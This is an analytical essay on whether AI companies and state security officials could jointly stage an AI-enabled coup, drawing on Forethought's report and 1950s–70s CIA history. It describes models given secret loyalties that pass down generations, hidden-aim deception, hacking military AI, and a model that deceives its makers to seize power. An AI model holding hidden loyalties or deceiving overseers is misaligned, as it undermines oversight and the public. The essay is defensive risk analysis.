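CIA officers knew what United Fruit wanted in Guatemala in 1952 and what ITT wanted in Chile in 1970, and they helped because they wanted the same result. These cases give reason to doubt that the state would stop an AI company, even though a company has no army and the intelligence services exist partly to spot threats to the government.

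An AI company might likewise meet little resistance if powerful officials shared its aim. What they could achieve together depends on how much AI can help carry out a coup.

### How AI could make a coup easier

The most detailed study is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. The researchers are most worried about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models.

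Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can leak documents and workers can strike. In October 1970 the CIA promised Chilean officers strong support for a coup, but the officers did not carry one out.

Plotters do not need most of the army, however. Davidson explains why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's theory, soldiers dread fighting one another and want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that the commanders support them. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers start to believe it and go along with the coup. A tenth of the army might be enough, even if most of the rest dislike the new leader, because none of them can safely find out what the others think. Davidson argues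 that a coup could succeed in the same way if a tenth of a country's military AI systems obeyed the plotters and the others did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could raise the risk of a coup. The first is AI systems that are openly loyal to whoever runs an institution. Suppose an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. Davidson thinks it might be legal today to program military robots simply to obey the president as commander in chief.

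AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive might replace his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, and tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass this loyalty on to the next, and eventually the armed forces would buy systems descended from these models. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a chosen moment. In April 2025 the report described this kind of deception as basic and easy to discover, but predicted that it would improve.

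The remaining danger is that only a few people can use the most powerful models. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive could demand a version without safety restrictions by saying it would make him more productive. One rough estimate is that an AI company in 2030 could run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a person. If each copy worked five times as many hours as a human employee, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain, which is far from certain. A plotter would have to take computing power away from paying customers, and someone might notice.

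All of this required much better AI than existed when the report came out. AI has improved quickly since, most clearly in hacking, where the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the American government in April 2026. The risk from open and secret loyalties also depends on how far governments and armies replace people with AI, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

### Which routes need both a company and officials?

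The report mostly covers scenarios in which a single leader or a small group acts from inside either a company or a government. The routes to power it describes differ in how much the company and the government would need each other.

| Route | What the company would do | What officials would do |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader | Build or supply it | Demand its obedience, then order the coup |
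| Military AI with a secret loyalty | Insert the loyalty | Buy the system, perhaps without knowing |
| Hacking military AI | Carry out the attack, or supply the model that does | Nothing, unless they are the attackers |
| Building a secret robot army | Design and manufacture it | Nothing, or pay for it by abusing military procurement |
| A head of state removing the checks on his power | Supply AI for strategy, surveillance and government work | Use it against opponents and to replace disloyal staff |
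| Officers deceiving the rest of the army through an AI adviser | Supply the adviser, perhaps innocently | Hack it and announce that the coup has succeeded |

A head of state who wanted obedient robots or a loyal AI civil service would need a company's help, unless the government could build frontier AI itself. The company might help unknowingly, for example by selling a system that followed lawful instructions and learning only later that a president had used it to dismantle the courts.

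A company or a group of officials could also act alone, but they would face different problems. A company has the best models by default, as Davidson told AXRP, but it has no authority over the armed forces and would have to hide what it was doing. Someone might test a stored copy of a model five years later and find its secret loyalty. The military would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than one, and its contractors might spot a flaw in the designs. The military also already looks for foreign spies in its supply chain. Davidson therefore thinks a coup by a company would be technically harder than one by a head of state.

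A president can do much of this openly and claim that it is legal. But he does not control the best models, and he would have to interfere heavily in their development to get them for himself and keep them from his opponents.

If an AI company and a security apparatus worked together, each could provide much of what the other lacked. Security officials could approve a system that inspectors might have rejected, and the company could give those officials a model that nobody else had. United Fruit's lobbyist and ITT went to the CIA for similar reasons.

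But an AI company and a security apparatus would have good reason to fear each other, whereas United Fruit didn't have to worry that the CIA would take over its plantations. Forethought notes that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI systems. A general or intelligence chief who joined a company's plot would have to ask why the company would keep him afterwards, and the company's leaders would have to ask the same about a president. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the American government puts all frontier AI development under one man, Nathan Reeves. He secretly makes the military's new weapons loyal to himself, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House.

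The scenario also shows why the authors oppose merging the frontier companies into a single government project unless other dangers make it necessary. Nobody outside such a project would have AI good enough to check its work, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. But a single project might better protect its models from foreign theft and face less pressure to cut corners on safety.

### What would still work if the two sides agreed?

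Forethought recommends that AI companies train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build a secret loyalty into a model. Companies should let independent auditors look for these loyalties and should apply their security rules to senior executives too. Governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup.

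Some of the proposed safeguards rely on the company and the government to restrain each other. One is a contract that lets each side veto dangerous projects. Another is the supplier's terms of service, which a government cannot change by itself. These safeguards would help against a president or a chief executive acting alone, but if both wanted to drop a restriction, they could sign a new contract.

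Safeguards that involve other people would hold up better. Models from one company could monitor those from another. The paper also recommends that companies share information about their models' abilities with many of their employees, outside auditors and legislators from all the major parties. This fits the two historical cases. State Department officials could stop the Guatemalan plot of 1952 once they heard about it, but they could not object to Track II in 1970 because Nixon had kept it secret from them.

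Training AI to obey the law would be only a partial solution. Much of what ITT did in 1970 was not clearly a crime under American law, so a law-abiding AI system could probably have helped it pay Alessandri. The paper itself raises the question of what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Senior officials involved in a plot could create such doubt more easily than a company acting alone, because they could produce legal opinions and signed orders.

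The authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They hope that most people who might seize power are opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. ITT fits this description fairly well, since it paid for an election campaign but stayed out of the riskier plan to wreck Chile's economy.

### Doubts about the report

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that a company's leaders might be too afraid of their own AI to attempt a coup. A model that can hide its loyalty from inspectors might also be deceiving the company and waiting to take power for itself. Even leaders who were 95 percent sure of the model's loyalty would accept a one in twenty chance of disaster by going ahead, and they already have comfortable lives.

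Davidson replied that the company could train the model to pass outsiders' tests while privately keeping more sophisticated tests that the model had never practised on. He also expects companies to release powerful models despite some risk of this kind. But he accepted Filan's point that to stage a coup, a company would have to get its AI into the armed forces faster than its rivals did, and that leaders who feared losing control of the AI might hesitate.

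The fear would deter only people who took the danger seriously, and a partnership with officials could weaken it. If the armed forces were already eager to buy the company's systems, its leaders would not have to push for faster adoption than was already planned.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises a more general objection to many warnings about AI and power, which is that concentration alone does not establish "catastrophe or permanent disempowerment". Anyone who predicts either also has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought argues that robots would replace the soldiers who might have refused, and that auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing. These explanations rest on arguments and imagined scenarios, because nobody has yet attempted such a coup. The two historical cases provide evidence for a simpler explanation,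 that the people responsible for correcting the company may not want to.

Fear of an AI-enabled coup could also make one more likely. A president who believed that his opponents might use AI to seize power could put his own allies in charge of the AI companies. He could justify this as a safeguard, and he might sincerely believe that it was one.

### AI companies and the American government in 2025 and 2026

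The frontier AI companies and the American security apparatus have grown closer since 2024. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. A year later the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

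Ties like these matter mainly because they make it easy for a company to reach senior officials, as John McCone's did for ITT in 1970. But they can also have innocent reasons. A company that foreign spies are trying to steal from has good reason to want a former NSA director, and armies have long bought technology from private firms.

The relationship has also produced a bitter public dispute. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its Claude models without restrictions, and according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted them for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Talks broke down in early 2026. The Pentagon, citing national security, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

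Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that its designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" by the Pentagon for publicly criticising the government's position, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. The newsletter article *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under the ruling, the Pentagon may still decide that Anthropic's restrictions make Claude unsuitable and buy from someone else. It may not order other agencies to cut ties with the company, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

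Anthropic had less success in Washington, where it had filed a separate and narrower case (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). In September the federal appeals court there upheld the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). An AI company therefore cannot yet be sure that the courts will protect it if it refuses what the military wants.

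The dispute is good evidence that AI companies and the security apparatus do not always want the same thing. It also shows how quickly officials can turn to another supplier. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI signed a contract for work on the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The timing does not prove that OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, but OpenAI's managers had just seen how the government could respond to a refusal.

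### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the security apparatus a formal role in judging new AI models. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to set up a classified process for testing how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which of them count as "covered frontier models". Companies can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to any other trusted partner, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

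Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic had to withdraw both models completely. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

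Nobody outside the government can be sure why it acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critical article from that month, says the government apparently acted because Amazon had reported a way around the model's safety restrictions. It adds that there had been no formal test or agreed threshold. Because the government was already fighting Anthropic in court, the author could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

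OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. The legal website Just Security had argued that the president could not create a compulsory permit system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. But the government had got much the same result by applying an existing export law to one company and making a request to OpenAI.

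These arrangements could make it harder for an AI company to hide a plot. The NSA has the expertise to examine a model closely, and it would see a covered model before almost anyone else outside the company. The order also requires protections against misuse by insiders.

The same access could help officials who wanted to misuse AI themselves. Forethought recommends showing powerful models to legislators and outside auditors as well as the executive branch, so that no small group has them to itself. The order gives Congress no role. In October, Conner wrote that the administration had still not published its framework for carrying out the order, and that it was unclear which models were covered. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly approve the Republican Party's national committee, but not the Democrats', as a trusted partner before an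 election. There is no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but under the present rules outsiders might not find out if they did.

### How far does the comparison hold?

United Fruit and ITT worked against governments in smaller countries, whose officers the United States was powerful enough to frighten or encourage. No stronger country could do the same to American officers. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers are also very reluctant to break the law and expect their colleagues to be too. He is more worried about elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their power, as in Venezuela. But a democratic tradition does not fully protect a country from a coup, since Chile had elected its presidents for four decades before its armed forces overthrew Allende.

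The comparison is closer for operations abroad. If a foreign government threatened an AI company's business, the company might help the CIA act against that government by writing propaganda, breaking into its networks or identifying officers who might change sides. The president would have to report the operation to Congress, though not necessarily the company's part in it.

An AI company would also differ from United Fruit and ITT in what it could contribute. Those companies mostly asked officials for help, and governments and armies supplied the decisive means, whereas an AI company could supply much of the means itself. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how such a company would behave, but they probably understate how useful it could be. By 1954 the CIA could manage without United Fruit, but officials who wanted to replace thousands of reluctant soldiers and civil servants with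 AI would need somebody's models.

AI companies are also rivals, and each would have strong reasons to report a competitor that was plotting with officials. The American companies in Chile, by contrast, mostly wanted the same thing from Washington, although they disagreed about how hard to press for it. Rivalry protects less well against officials, because they can give their business to whichever company asks the fewest questions. That protection would also disappear if one company got far ahead. In April 2025 Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on a well-known test of difficult science questions, and expected rising costs to reduce the number of serious competitors.

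Nothing suggests that officials punished ITT for ignoring the CIA's request about Chile's economy. Anthropic, by contrast, had to go to court to defend its other business after it turned down the Pentagon's terms in 2026. The state's power over AI companies makes it less likely that one of them could seize power against the government's wishes. But officials planning something illegal might not need a willing partner, because they could threaten a company that refused. The company's leaders also might not know what the plan was for.

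The best reason to take the comparison seriously is that the earlier plots needed many people, and many of them hesitated, talked or kept copies. Somoza's son gave away the 1952 operation with a careless question, and ITT could not safely destroy its Chilean records after a young lawyer who had read them threatened to expose the company. A company that used AI for its legal work and correspondence would have fewer employees who could expose it. Forethought suggests training AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Executives would then have to alter the systems first, and a colleague or an auditor might notice.
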